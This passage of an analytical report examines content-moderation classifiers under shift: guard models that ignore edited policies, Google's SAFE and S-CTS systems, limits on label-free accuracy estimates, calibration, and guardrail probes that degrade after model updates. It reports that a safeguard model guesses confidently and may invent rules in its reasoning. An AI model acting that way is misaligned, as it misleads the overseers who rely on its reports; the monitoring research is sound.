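The Bluesky test showed that these models can apply a policy, but it used one fixed policy and so didn't test whether they will follow changes to it. Majumdar and colleagues call the effect of policy changes an open question. The case for this approach depends on the answer, and several experiments from 2026 give reasons for doubt.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took content that broke a rule in the policy supplied with it, deleted that rule and asked models to classify the content again. The correct answer was now "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave that answer 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to follow supplied policies, gave it only 36% of the time. Changing only the order of the rules cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

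A model that keeps flagging content after the rule against it has been removed is applying some idea of harm from its training. If this happened on the network, staff would delete a rule and the model would still demote many of the posts they meant to allow. The outdated premise would again be in the model's weights, and staff would be less likely to suspect it because the policy document was up to date.

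Larger models have the same weakness, at least with images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 265 images with different policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some policies but not others. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity that a family policy forbids. Besides accuracy, the paper computed a policy-shift score, which rewards a model only when its verdicts on the same image change correctly with the policy.

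| Model | Accuracy | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

People reached 89% accuracy on the same task. Labs have released stronger models since, and these may follow policies better.

The last row is the best evidence against this objection. Song and colleagues made PolicyShiftGuard-7B by training the model in the first row on pairs of examples with the same image but different policies and right answers. Chakrabarti and colleagues had similarly trained CoPE on policies that contradict one another, so that it could not get the answers right from general notions of what looks harmful. *SingGuard* (2026) also warns that a new policy in the prompt may not change a model's judgment, so it trains on edited policies.

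This training seems to work, but less well on new kinds of policy. On policies outside its training, PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 70% accurate, compared with 78% for Gemini 3 Flash, though PolicyShiftGuard-7B still had the higher policy-shift score, 70 against 56. Before relying on a policy edit, an operator can run the same check on a few hundred posts that the old and new policies treat differently, counting how many verdicts change.

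Another option is to show the model past decisions. In *Case as Judge* (2026), staff change the outcome by updating a library of cases, without changing the model or its instructions. For the best models in the Bluesky test, ten typical examples per label worked about as well as written rules. But the examples made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower, and past decisions don't help with a kind of post that nobody has judged yet.

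### SAFE and the behaviour of accounts

A model that follows its policy perfectly can still assess only the post itself. On video platforms, some groups run many channels and use AI to fill them with cheap videos. Each video is new, so software that looks for copies finds no match, and a single video may look harmless.

*The Synthetic Gap* (Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE), a Google system for investigating such groups. SAFE consists of several agents, which are programs built around language models, each with its own task.

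- The **root agent** receives a cluster of channels that other software has marked as suspicious. It assigns work to the other agents, checks their findings and decides whether the cluster is a coordinated campaign or ordinary activity.
- The **content agent** looks for signs of mass production, such as scripts that recur across channels. One of its models has had extra training on existing policies. Another works from a few examples and looks for videos that break the spirit of a policy without breaking its wording.
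- The **behaviour agent** examines devices, network connections and upload times. It might report that every channel uses the same version of an operating system and uploads within the same five seconds.
- The **cluster agent** examines how the channels are connected to one another.

A video generator changes only the video, so behaviour is still informative when every video is unique. The same people still have to upload the results, often with one script on a few machines. Suppose two unrelated channels each upload once a day at a random time. The chance that they upload within five seconds of each other is about 1 in 8,640 on a given day, and about 1 in 645 billion on three given days in a row.

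Real uploads aren't random. Many creators schedule videos for exactly six o'clock, and a broadcaster may run thirty local channels from one office. Matching upload times are therefore stronger evidence when combined with other evidence, such as shared devices. If 60% of mass-produced clusters and 0.2% of ordinary ones shared both devices and upload times, that pattern would multiply the odds of mass production by 300. In the running example, a video's polish no longer changes the odds that it is useful.

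This fits the earlier experiment on social media bots, where a classifier that used account behaviour kept its accuracy after researchers disguised the accounts' text. But operators of such networks can also change their behaviour, for example by spreading uploads over the day and renting different devices. That costs them more than rewording a script, which gives the platform an advantage, though perhaps a temporary one.

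Mathur and colleagues define the synthetic gap as the time between the appearance of a new type of generative AI attack and the deployment of a countermeasure. The detection gap ends earlier, when the platform notices the attack. If a new kind of video starts to spread on 1 March, the platform notices on 20 March and a working filter goes live on 10 April, the detection gap is 19 days and the synthetic gap is 40. SAFE mainly shortens the investigation between noticing the attack and deploying the countermeasure. It can't investigate clusters missed by the software that runs before it, and the paper acknowledges that signals of coordination often miss cases.

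*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 experts in online harms such as scams and extremism. The experts expected generative AI to help attackers outpace existing defences at first, and to make stronger defences possible later.

### What Google has measured

The SAFE paper's abstract says that early deployment significantly sped up the identification of new threats and reduced investigation time, but doesn't say by how much. The argument for this approach depends most on the ability to keep up with changing policies, which the paper describes only as a plan by SAFE's developers to add a "policy understanding skill" to the content agent.

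*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, reports that a related Google system, the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS), halved the average time for reviewing synthetic content and cut the time for confirming a cluster by 32%. An abstract on lead author Abhinav Mathur's Google Research profile describes a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week, in which the system routed 74% of cases automatically and saved more than 1,100 hours of review a week. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of legitimate channels, which would be at most eight a week even if every candidate were legitimate.

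These are the results for the part that uses a language model.

| Type of AI-generated content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approval | 72% | 95% |

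Google set the system to avoid wrongful removals, so when it called something a violation it was nearly always right, but it missed almost a third of the sexual content. The last row is more worrying because 28% of the system's approvals in a child-safety category were wrong. According to the paper, S-CTS reverses fewer than 1% of its decisions, but people have little reason to contest a wrongful approval, so the reversal rate is a poor measure of misses.

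There is less evidence for the paper's claims about adapting to new generators. S-CTS uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The developers hypothesise that when a new video generator appears, they can retrain these added weights quickly and with far fewer labels than a conventional classifier would need. They had too few labelled examples from generators such as Sora and Kling to test this. The method would still require retraining, even if it took less time and fewer labels.

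In S-CTS, the language model's decisions expire after a set period, so the platform doesn't keep acting on old evidence. This feature is worth copying whatever classifier a platform uses.

Neither system would help the imaginary professional network much. S-CTS targets coordinated mass production rather than single uploads, to protect artists who experiment with AI. The network's filler comes from thousands of real members who are behaving normally. They have separate devices, post at different times and happen to use the same writing tools.

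### Out-of-date knowledge and guessing

A language model's training data end on some date, and editing a policy gives the model no information about later events. Suppose a policy forbids false claims about companies, and a member writes in September that an airline went bankrupt in August. If the model's training data end in June, everything in them about the airline suggests that the post is false, so the model can demote an accurate post even when it applies the policy without error.

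The CoPE paper avoided this problem by leaving out every policy that required judging whether a claim was true. Its results therefore support using such a model to recognize a threat or an insult, but not to recognize misinformation or check the invented figures in the network's posts.

An operator might tell the model to pass a post to a person when it is unsure, as OpenAI's guide recommends for ambiguous cases. This helps only if the model's answers reflect its uncertainty. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard without internet access on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The larger version answered 14.2% correctly and 82.2% incorrectly, and didn't answer the other 3.6%. When it couldn't answer correctly, it guessed 96% of the time instead of leaving the question unanswered.

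SimpleQA's questions are hard and don't test classification, so the model won't be wrong this often about ordinary posts. But a model that guesses so readily about facts is unlikely to escalate most of the posts it should. Operators would do better to decide which posts to escalate outside the model, for example by sending every post that reports a recent event to a person or a system with current sources. The model's written reasoning isn't a reliable warning either, since OpenAI says it can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy.

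The obvious remedy is retrieval, in which software searches for current documents and adds them to the prompt. In the airline example, a news report from August would supply the missing fact. But the search has to find the right report, and some search models tend to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones. The language model also has to rely on the report rather than on what it learned in training.

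### Reading text that has moved on

*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested how well models use a text that differs from what they saw in training. The researchers took six sets of questions about Wikipedia passages and collected later versions of the passages, edited by volunteers, that still contained the answers. Eight models answered the questions. Their training data was public, so the researchers could measure how closely each passage resembled the version in that data, on a scale up to 1.

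Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar, by an average of 6.6 points across models and tasks for each 0.1 drop in similarity. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one model scored 71.1% on the most familiar passages and 12.5% on the least familiar. People who answered a sample of the questions showed no consistent decline, so the edits hadn't simply made the passages worse.

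The design of the test may explain why the model scored 12.5% on yes-or-no questions, far below the 50% expected from coin tosses. The test excluded every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage. The model's unaided answers to the remaining yes-or-no questions were usually wrong, so a model that ignored the passage would score close to zero. When the passage looked unfamiliar, the model may have given the same answer it would have given without it, though the least familiar group may also have contained very few passages. If so, retrieval would fail in the cases where an operator most needs it.

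The strongest reply is that the models were small and weak, with at most 13 billion parameters. The test required public training data, which leading models don't have. The decline was also much smaller on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. There it was about 2.4 points for each 0.1 of similarity. Still, asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and repeating the test on a leading model would require its developer's help.

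If a language model's accuracy falls with distance from its training data, a platform that uses one to classify posts will tend to make more errors on people who write about new subjects or in new language. A nurse's account of a new procedure, or a joke in this month's slang, is further from the training data than polished filler, which is made of phrases that are common in it.

### Fluent posts and vague rules

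Replacing a fixed classifier with a language model could also bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Language models used as graders have tended to score AI-written essays above human ones, and when Shaib and colleagues gave reasoning models a guide to slop, the models missed most of the passages that editors had marked. A network that used such a model to judge whether posts are useful might pay more for much the same results as before.

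A written policy can tell the model to ignore polish, but the experiments with deleted rules show that an instruction doesn't reliably displace what a model learned in training. Whoever writes the policy also has to think of mentioning emptiness. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide defines spam to include "low-value promotional content", yet it lists "This tool changes lives" as acceptable, under the heading of vague benefit statements. That may be a sensible rule for spam, but a network that used it to judge quality would approve the kind of sentence it wanted to demote.

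Changing that line takes a minute, but writing a good replacement is harder. To train CoPE, Chakrabarti and colleagues needed policies clear enough that people applying them separately would agree almost completely, with an F1 of at least 0.9. Professional editors agree little more than chance on whether a text is slop, so a policy that simply bans slop would fail this requirement.

An operator can measure how much polish affects its model's decisions by using the method from the search experiments. Staff take 500 ordinary posts, have a writing tool polish each one without adding content, and run both versions through the model. If the model promotes 40% of the originals and 55% of the polished copies, polish alone raises the promotion rate by 15 percentage points. Staff can then edit the policy and rerun the posts the same afternoon, which they couldn't do with a classifier that takes weeks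 to retrain.

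## Whether harm can be recognised without new labels

If software could tell a harmful shift from a harmless one using only inputs and scores, an operator could use human reviewers only in emergencies. Otherwise, people have to keep labelling posts even when nothing looks wrong. Supporters of automatic monitoring and continuous labelling disagree most about whether software can do this, and a theorem partly settles the question.

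Garg and colleagues prove that an operator who knows the exact distribution of posts and labels at launch, and the exact distribution of posts now, still can't work out the accuracy of every possible classifier. The operator also needs assumptions about the shift that leave only one possible value for P(Y | X), the current probability of each label given the post. Those probabilities are enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy without new labels is, in general, as hard as finding that classifier.

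### Two cases with the same inputs and scores

The imaginary network's polish classifier is enough for a proof. The share of polished posts has risen from 44% to 90%, which has two possible explanations. In the better-writers case, members have learned to write well, and a polished post still has a 73% chance of being useful. In the polished-filler case, worked through earlier, AI tools polish useful and useless posts alike, and only 20% of posts are useful.

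| Per 1,000 posts | Better writers | Polished filler |
|---|---|---|
| Polished, scoring 0.73 | 900 | 900 |
| Unpolished, scoring 0.14 | 100 | 100 |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Useful posts among the polished | 655 | 180 |
| Useful posts among the unpolished | 14 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 74% | 26% |

Any method without new labels has to work from the launch data, the classifier and the new posts. These are identical in the two cases, so the method gives the same answer in both. Average confidence gives 74%, which is right for the better writers and 48 points too high for the filler. An answer of 50% has the smallest possible worst-case error, but it would still be 24 points out in both cases. No number of extra posts would help, because they would only make the estimate of the polished share more precise.

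Alarms have the same problem. Suppose the network accepts a rise of up to ten percentage points in its error rate. The better writers raise it by six points, which is harmless, and the filler raises it by 54. An alarm that receives the same data in both cases is equally likely to sound. If the network limits false alarms to 5%, it will detect the filler at most 5% of the time.

Garg and colleagues' general proof works for any kind of input. Suppose two sets of label probabilities, P and Q, both fit everything the operator knows. A classifier could label a post "useless" if it is more likely to be useful under P than under Q, and "useful" if it is less likely to be useful under P. This classifier makes more errors if P is true than if Q is, and the operator can't tell which is true.

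The theorem means that a label-free estimate is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. It doesn't imply that every such estimate is wrong, or that shifts like the polished filler are common.

### Whether covariate shift or label shift is plausible

Supporters of automatic monitoring can reply that a reasonable assumption is enough. Covariate shift assumes that a polished post is as likely to be useful as before, which rules out the filler case and leaves 74% as the only answer. Label shift also gives a single answer whenever it fits the data, but the earlier calculation showed that it can't produce a polished share of 90%.

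At a polished share of 70%, both assumptions fit, but they give different answers.

| Explanation for 70% polished posts | Useful posts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: polish means what it did | 55% | 77% |
| Label shift: useful and useless posts look as they did | 83% | 80% |
| AI tools polish 70% of posts, useful or not | 20% | 38% |

Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves. A method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and you can't tell from the inputs which has happened. For the network, relying on the label-shift estimate is the more dangerous mistake. Extra polish counts as evidence of more useful posts, so their estimated share would double while the feed filled with filler.

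Label shift describes AI-generated content poorly because writing tools change how useless posts look. Covariate shift is no more plausible when the inputs are surface traits, because AI can break the link between a trait and quality, as it seems to have done for tailored proposals on Freelancer.com. It is more plausible when the input is the full text of a post, which should get the same label in either year if reviewers' standards haven't changed.

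### Whether richer inputs can separate the cases

Suppose the network also records whether each post contains specific detail. At launch, 345 of every 440 polished posts contain it, as do 30 of every 560 unpolished posts. Suppose also that 90% of detailed posts and 10% of other posts are useful, whether or not they are polished. These figures reproduce the launch data exactly.

The two cases now look different. Among the better writers, 78% of polished posts still contain detail. In the polished-filler case, only one post in eight does. Importance weighting on both traits estimates accuracy at 74% for the better writers and 26% for the filler, so the network would detect the problem without labelling any new posts.

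This works only while detail distinguishes the better writers' posts from the filler. If writing tools start inventing details, the filler can have the same mix of polish and detail as those posts, and the original proof applies again with two traits instead of one. The network could add a third trait, but tools might imitate that too.

Using the full text avoids this regress when a label depends only on the text, but not when it depends on whether the text is true. If a nurse reports her ward's real infection rate and another member invents the same figure in the same words, no analysis of the text can distinguish the real report from the invented one.

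Richer inputs also make it harder to meet a second condition, that the launch data include the kinds of post that arrive later. Without such data, assuming covariate shift is not enough to get an answer. The launch data included plenty of polished posts, but perhaps hardly any flawless filler. If so, software has to extrapolate, and Garg and colleagues' experiments show how much less accurate estimates can then become. For images of living things, the average error of their own method was 4.2 points when the new images showed familiar subtypes and 11.4 when the subtypes were unfamiliar. For images of objects, it rose from 10.3 to 18.3. They also tuned a different method on labelled examples of shifts within the familiar subtypes. This reduced its error on unfamiliar subtypes of living things from 24.4 points to 13.3, which was still higher than the error of their own untuned method.

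Records of behaviour, such as how long a post took to write, may help when the text alone doesn't. If most polished posts took under a minute, members probably haven't become careful writers. But a nurse who dictates her notes to a writing tool may be just as quick, so the network would still need to know how often quickly written posts are useful.

### How many labels it takes

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (July 2026), Han, Qu and colleagues proved a related limit and worked out how many labels are needed to overcome it. A prediction set is a list of the answers that a classifier can't rule out. For a post on the network, the set could contain "useful", "useless" or both, and the network might send every post with both answers to a reviewer.

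Han and colleagues want a separate guarantee for each category, for example that at least 90% of useless posts get a set of answers that includes "useless". A classifier can meet any such guarantee by always returning both answers, but then reviewers have to read everything. It is harder to meet the guarantee while keeping the sets small.

Suppose the inputs look the same whether the useless posts all have low scores or many of them have high scores. A rule that is safe in both situations has to include "useless" in the sets for many high-scoring posts. If those posts are all useful, reviewers read them unnecessarily. Han and colleagues prove that every label-free rule, including one that uses random choices, leads to some unnecessary reading of this kind.

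Labels remove the uncertainty. With K categories and a tolerated error of ε in each category's score threshold, the number of labels needed per category grows in proportion to

log K / ε²

Halving the tolerated error takes four times as many labels. No plan that fixes the number of labels per category in advance can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, but the proof does not cover other plans.

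Their method also needs a minimum number of labels per category, below which it has to leave every answer in the set. For sets that include the right answer 90% of the time, with 95% confidence that this holds in every category, the minimum is 42 labels per category with two categories and 74 with sixty. If 20% of the network's posts are useful, reviewers would have to label about 210 random posts to find 42 useful ones. To find 42 examples of a violation that occurs in one post in 1,000, they would have to label about 42,000.

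Their experiments also show that a high average can hide failures in individual categories. Image classifiers calibrated on clip art and tested on photographs produced sets of possible labels that included the right answer 98% of the time overall, but 19% in the worst category. Setting a separate threshold for each category, using only the old labels, raised the worst figure to 86%. The same method did not help when a model that recognizes human actions moved to another dataset, where the sets still included the right answer only about 50% of the time overall. It was not possible to predict from the old thresholds alone whether the method would help.

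Certifying a classifier's precision is a simpler task, and the number of labels it takes depends mostly on how close the precision is to the required minimum. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of the decisions a system acts on are right. If 95% are right, 179 labels give an 80% chance of certifying this. Certifying fifty categories at once takes 450 labels per category, or 13,407 per category if only 91% of decisions are right. A collapse like the polished filler is far from the minimum, so a small sample would reveal it.

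Software can still direct reviewers to likely mistakes without new labels. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict whether a guardrail (a classifier that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs) decided correctly. On unfamiliar datasets, these models were good at ranking right decisions above wrong ones, but even the best-calibrated model had a gap of about 20 points between its confidence and its accuracy. An operator could use such a ranking to choose which posts to check, but not to estimate the error rate.

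*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses a small sample of current labels to train a second model that predicts when the old classifier is right. This can take fewer labels than retraining the classifier, because it may be easier to learn where the classifier fails than to relearn the whole task.

### How well confidence survives a shift

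Average confidence is accurate for the better writers because the classifier's scores stay calibrated. There was already good evidence in 2019 that calibration often fails. That year, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues) tested classifiers of images, newsgroup posts and advertising clicks on increasingly altered data, including photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Calibration got worse as the shift grew, whichever method produced the confidence scores.

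One of those methods was temperature scaling, which divides a model's outputs by a single number chosen on held-out data from the training period. It worked on familiar data and small shifts but not on large shifts, and on the advertising data it made the probabilities worse than no correction did. Ensembles, which average the answers of several separately trained networks, generally did best, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

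Newer image models do better. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and tested them on realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Models that started from a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles still improved calibration.

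Part of the improvement may come from two errors cancelling out. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image models are underconfident on familiar photographs. A shift in the inputs usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which brings these models' confidence closer to their accuracy. On a newly collected version of a standard test set, the average gap between the two shrank by 2.2 to 3.7 points for recent models and grew by 1.6 to 5.1 points for older ones.

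An operator who corrects the underconfidence at launch loses this protection. Under the strongest distortions, one recent model, EVA, had a gap 3.4 points larger with temperature scaling than without it. Not all newer models are well calibrated, either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models pretrained on satellite and other Earth-observation data had larger calibration errors under shift than general image models, at every strength of every distortion.

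The evidence on content moderation is less encouraging. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Even two of the better-calibrated models had average gaps of more than ten points between confidence and accuracy. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the smallest average gap was 8.75 points, but Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate models, had less reliable confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, found that general-purpose language models are overconfident too.

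Better calibration would make label-free estimates more accurate for many shifts. But it can't distinguish the two cases, because the scores are the same in both and can be calibrated in only one.

### A reported collapse and what survives of it

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports alarming figures on the confidence of toxicity classifiers. In the systems it studied, a language model turns each comment into an embedding, and a small classifier scores the embedding. If the operator updates the language model but not the classifier, the classifier receives embeddings it wasn't built for.

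The researchers trained such classifiers using 10,000 comments from news sites, then added simulated drift to the embeddings. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. At a drift of 0.02, AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifiers made 72% of their errors with confidence above 0.8. According to the abstract, a drift of 0.02 turns the embedding by about 1°.

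That angle is wrong for the random noise that the paper's appendix describes. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its typical length is

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The embedding has a length of 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to it. The angle is therefore about arctan(0.60), or 31°.

An angle of 1° fits a different test in the same paper, where the researchers moved every embedding a total distance of 0.02 in one fixed direction. This shift adds nearly the same amount to every comment's total, so the ranking of comments, and with it the AUC, should barely change. Yet the paper reports that fixed-direction drift, at its maximum strength, also reduced AUC to about chance. The published formulas don't explain this result.

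The paper's appendix doesn't explain the sudden collapse under random noise. It calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at a drift of 0.02 and treats this as the point where classification fails. But the ratio is of squared quantities, so a typical comment's score would be 1.67 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the noise would reverse only about 5% of such answers. The paper also reports that drift below 0.01 reduces AUC by less than 5%. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, doubling the drift to 0.02 should leave AUC above 70%.

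The confidence figures have a smaller inconsistency. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, so 48.3% of answers were wrong. If 72% of those were confident, confident errors should make up 35% of all answers, but the paper gives 38.4%. The figures may come from different runs.

The general mechanism still holds despite these objections. Random changes can move inputs to the wrong side of the decision boundary without bringing them closer to it on average, so accuracy can fall much further than confidence. The experiment doesn't show that a 1° change is enough, or that real updates have this effect. Sahoo and colleagues say the size of drift in real updates is unknown.

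A test on the classifier's outputs would almost certainly detect the fall in mean confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 across the 2,000 test comments, which is far too large to be chance. The operator would know that something had changed but could badly underestimate the damage.

### What real model updates do

Later studies replaced the simulated drift with real updates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that work on a language model's internal activations) to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each of four models. In the successors trained on another model's reasoning, the activations for individual prompts had rotated by about 16° to 38°, a range that includes the 31° calculated above. Yet AUC changed by between −1.5 and +5.3 points across all the successors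 and both test sets. The probes probably kept working because real updates move the activations for similar prompts in similar ways, instead of scattering them as random noise does.

Other updates did more damage. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning a small model lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 8 to 10 points. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), the median loss after fine-tuning was 4 to 6 points, depending on the method. These losses matter, but performance stayed well above chance.

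A classifier can also fail seriously while its AUC stays stable, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that probes flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language models with updated versions. In the worst of their 18 main tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test where that share at least doubled or halved.

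One good remedy needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, scores them again after the update, and estimates the new false-flag rate from the mean and spread of those scores. In the first set of updates tested, this check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had changed by at least a factor of two, and correctly cleared 90% of the rest.

The check works because the prompts are still harmless after the update, so the old labels are still correct. The labels on Sahoo and colleagues' comments also stay correct, so an operator who rescored those comments after each update would discover a collapse in AUC immediately. But rescoring old posts can't detect what AI-generated content has done to new ones. The polish classifier would still be 80% accurate on the launch posts when its accuracy on the current feed was 26%.

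### A test on live data

The theorem does not show how often real shifts resemble the polished filler. A platform could find out by running label-free alarms alongside audit samples on its live data.

1. Engineers choose the alarms' settings using only data from before the trial.
2. Reviewers label a random sample every week, whether or not an alarm has sounded, without knowing the scores or the alarms.
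3. Analysts record which weeks had an error rate above the tolerated level, which alarms sounded, and how late they were.

Labelling only after an alarm would defeat the purpose, because nobody would find the failures that the alarms missed.

Suppose the network follows 20 combinations of classifier and language for a year, with 100 labels a week for each. At two minutes per label, the 104,000 labels would take about 3,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for two full-time reviewers. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the trial would reveal collapses but not small declines. A platform that already labels large samples every day, like Pinterest, could run the alarms on its stored data and compare them with those labels.

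Analysts can judge an alarm by comparing the share of harmful weeks it catches with its false-alarm rate in harmless weeks. If it sounds in 5% of harmless weeks and 80% of harmful ones, real shifts usually leave traces in the inputs or scores. If it sounds in 5% of both, it does not distinguish harmful weeks from harmless ones, which is the situation the theorem describes. Analysts should report weeks with a surge of AI-generated content separately, because an alarm could catch every broken database and still miss AI-generated filler.

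## How far deployed classifiers have failed, on the public record

Until a platform publishes such a trial, outsiders have to judge deployed classifiers from company announcements, removal counts and estimates by firms that sell AI-content detectors. These sources provide strong evidence that AI-generated content has grown quickly, but much less evidence about whether ranking and quality classifiers made more mistakes as a result.

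### What the companies have disclosed

Of LinkedIn, YouTube, Spotify and Deezer, only Deezer publishes a running count of AI-generated uploads. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reports that Deezer counted 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, 20,000 in April and over 30,000 in September. The September figure was more than 28% of daily deliveries, according to Music Week's *Spotify cleans up AI slop with more protections for real artists*. The share reached nearly half in spring 2026, and Deezer has since announced that the share passed 50%.

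These tracks made up only about 0.5% of streams on Deezer in September 2025. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so the low share doesn't show that a ranking classifier can resist AI music.

Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months. Its list of spam tactics includes mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, all of which people can produce without AI. Some headlines still described all 75 million tracks as AI-generated.

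The same figure appeared again in July 2026, when Sam Duboff, a Spotify marketing and policy executive, put removals at over 75 million "in the last year", according to Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks*. The two 12-month periods overlap by only about two months, so either removals barely changed or Duboff was repeating the old figure.

The count can't be a share of new uploads either. Duboff also said Spotify receives around 100,000 songs a day, or 36.5 million a year, which is about half the number it removed. The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* reports that Spotify caught some of the tracks before upload, which explains part of the mismatch. Others may have been on the service for years.

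The figure of 130,000 YouTube channels comes from Google researchers, who described how the service cleared that many low-quality channels in six months, according to 凤凰网's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. YouTube responded that academic research doesn't reflect the many layers of protection it uses to enforce its policies. The figure is therefore not an official enforcement total, and it doesn't measure how many such channels remain.

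According to the marketing software company Oktopost, LinkedIn announced detectors for generic posts and automated comments in May 2026 and reported an initial accuracy of 94%. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of such a detector, because if 6% of posts were generic, a program that never flagged anything would also be 94% accurate.

LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, also said that August that views of what the company classifies as slop had fallen 40% in a few weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). LinkedIn's own classifier decides what counts as slop, so the figure would also improve if the classifier missed more of it. For example, if it recognized 80% of slop views in July but only 48% in August, because people had changed how they write, the reported number would fall by 40% even though members saw as much slop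 as before.

That could happen if the classifier relies on traits that are easy to remove. TechRadar reports that LinkedIn's targets include posts with obvious marks of AI writing, such as overused dashes and "it's not X, it's Y" phrases. Members can edit these out without adding substance. TechSpot notes that LinkedIn hasn't said whether the total volume of AI content is falling.

### Outside estimates of AI's share

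The largest outside estimates come from GPTZero and Pangram, which sell AI-content detectors and collect data through browser extensions that check posts as people scroll. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports GPTZero's results, and *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports Pangram's.

| | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct posts | 43 million | 1 million |
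| Collected in 2026 | 23 February to 31 October | 24 April to early July |
| Source | People using the extension | Extension users who agreed to share data |
| Flagged, all platforms | 18% (five platforms, from July) | 13.8% (posts and replies over 50 words) |
| Flagged, LinkedIn | 42% | Over 40% of long posts |
| Flagged, X | 13% | 10% |
| Flagged, Reddit | About 5% | 4.4% |

The two LinkedIn figures are close but measure different things. Pangram's covers only long posts. Spero also reports that LinkedIn supplied a third of all items scanned and 62% of those flagged, which implies that Pangram flagged about 26% of LinkedIn items when shorter posts and comments are included (0.62 × 13.8% ÷ 0.33).

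Neither sample is random. People may install a detector because their feeds annoy them, and may then use those feeds differently. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports that one user, a software engineer in Manchester, said he won't open posts that the tool flags. 404 Media argues that Pangram's method may still be more useful than counting everything online, because it measures what people encounter. This is an advantage, but both firms count each post once, whether it has ten views or a million.

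Detector errors matter more for Reddit's figure than for LinkedIn's. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts, false flags account for less than one percentage point of LinkedIn's 42%, but they could make up a fifth of Reddit's 5%. GPTZero's figure for YouTube, also about 5%, covers text and doesn't measure how many videos are AI-generated.

Changes in the sample also make the trend less clear than it appears in the headlines. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the average share of posts GPTZero flagged rose from 10% in February to 19% in July, but the February figure covers three platforms and the July figure covers five. The added platforms included Facebook, where GPTZero flagged 25% of posts. The rise on LinkedIn alone, from about 30% in March to 42% in July, is better evidence of growth, though the people using the extension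 may have changed too.

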